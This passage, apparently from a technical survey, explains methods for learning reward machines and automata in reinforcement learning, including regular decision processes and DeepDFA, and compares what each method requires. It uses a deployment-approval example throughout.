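These methods also need reliable records. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* points out that if rewards vary randomly, the same trace can earn different amounts, and no ordinary reward machine fits both records. The agent can average the rewards over repeated traces, but only if it can reproduce the trace on demand. Wrong event labels cause a similar problem. Verginis, Köprülü and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics*, note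 that a solver may then keep building larger machines when no machine fits the records, so continued growth is a warning sign that the records are unreliable.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) presents a method that infers the reward machine without rewards or labels, using only raw states and information about the policy that produced them. The method therefore suits a designer who can observe a competent agent but not its rewards.

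### Regular decision processes

In some environments, history affects the agent's next observation as well as its reward. For example, a door may open only if someone granted access earlier. In a regular decision process, a hidden finite automaton reads all past actions and observations, and its state determines the probabilities of the next observation and reward for each action.

In *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes*, Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2024) learn this automaton from a fixed set of recorded episodes. At each time step, the algorithm extends every known state with every recorded action and observation. It merges two of these extensions if the continuations recorded after them have statistically similar frequencies.

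Comparing continuations can separate the two signs in the T-maze even when the agent moves at random, because turning up can lead to a reward only after the "up" sign. The probability of success alone cannot separate them, since the agent succeeds equally often after either sign.

Learning the automaton is difficult because any particular continuation is rare. In the T-maze, its probability under random moves falls exponentially as the corridor gets longer. Deb and colleagues therefore compare simple groups of continuations, such as all those in which a certain observation occurs. For a short T-maze, their algorithm learned an automaton with 18 states and earned an average reward of 4. FlexFringe, a standard automaton-learning program, learned one with 29 states and earned no reward. In the largest environment, the new method earned 0.91 and FlexFringe 0.33, but the new method's automaton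 had 5,134 states and FlexFringe's had 897.

With enough data, the algorithm finds the smallest correct automaton with high probability. It needs more episodes when the rarest combination of state, action and observation is rarer, and when the differences between states are smaller. If the recorded agent never deployed after a code change, its episodes would not show the reward for doing so, however many were recorded.

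### Building an automaton into the network

Automaton learners normally need a labelling function. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026), in *DeepDFA*, address the opposite case, in which the designer knows the automaton but cannot detect its events. A neural network estimates the probability of each event from an image, and a second layer updates the probability of each automaton state. For the approval bit, the update is

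P(u on) = P(a) + P(d) × previous P(u on)

If u is off and the network assigns a 90% probability to an approval, P(u on) becomes 0.9. If it then assigns 80% to a deployment and 20% to a code change, P(u on) falls to 0.72. The calculation is differentiable, so ordinary training can use errors in the predicted reward to correct the event detector. The agent alternates between this training and learning a policy that takes the observation and the state probabilities as input.

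Umili and colleagues tested DeepDFA in a grid world with items such as a pickaxe and lava. They compared it with a recurrent network that had no information about the automaton and a reward machine that received perfect event labels. All three used the A2C algorithm. When the rewards reflected progress through the automaton, the agents with perfect labels reached the maximum of 100, and DeepDFA came close. The recurrent network converged to worse policies, especially in tasks that included items to avoid.

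DeepDFA worked less well when the agent earned a reward only for finishing. In one task, the agent has to visit a pickaxe, lava and a door in any order. A reward at the end shows that the last item was one of the three, but not which one, and unsuccessful episodes give no information. On tasks with items to avoid, both DeepDFA and the reward machine with perfect labels ended with rewards near 0. Their agents learned to avoid the penalties but not to complete the task, so poor exploration also contributed.

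A supplied automaton can help even without reinforcement learning. On surveillance videos in which two people meet or walk together, DeepDFA had an F1 score (which accounts for both missed and false detections) of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for a transformer and 0.56 for an LSTM. The test set contained only three videos, so the difference between DeepDFA and the transformer is uncertain.

Dewidar and Umili train the automaton as well as the event detector. The designer chooses how many events and states to allow, and training adjusts everything else to predict the rewards. In similar grid worlds, agents using this method generally earned more reward than agents using recurrent networks, especially on tasks with items to avoid. Allowing 30 states instead of 5 made little difference, but every experiment used the correct number of events. The experiments measured only reward, so they do not show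 whether the learned automaton matches the true one.

These layers also make old experience harder to reuse. As the event detector improves, its earlier estimates of the automaton's state become outdated. A program that stores past steps for later training has to recalculate those estimates, or the policy will learn from wrong states.

### Choosing a remedy

The studies use different tasks and measures, so their scores do not rank the methods. The table compares what each one requires.

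| Method | What the designer must supply | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-Predictor | a check of finished runs | a second network and many runs, some of them successful | accurate predictions but a low return |
| smallest reward machine | event labels and consistent rewards | a search that can take exponential time | repeated contradictions or a growing machine |
| L* | event labels and a way to produce requested traces | many attempts per trace | unanswered questions or an oversized automaton |
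| regular decision process | recorded episodes that cover the relevant behaviour | data for rare states and small differences | low reward, or states that change when data is added |
| DeepDFA | the automaton | frequent informative rewards | events confused with each other |
| DeepDFA with a learned automaton | the number of events and a limit on states | more quantities to learn from the same rewards | good reward predictions in training but errors on new traces |

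If a release system has a readable event log but an unknown reward rule, the natural choice is to infer the smallest reward machine. The true machine has only two states, short episodes are enough to find it, and a person can check the result on test traces such as a, c, d. If the rule is known but approvals appear only in free text, DeepDFA fits better, as long as the system deploys often enough to give the detector feedback. Actor-Predictor is useful when the designer can only judge finished runs, or when the pattern requires more counting than an automaton of manageable size can do.

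If an inferred automaton has no counter, the designer can also translate it into a PLTL formula and compare that formula with the rule they intended, an advantage over a network's hidden features.
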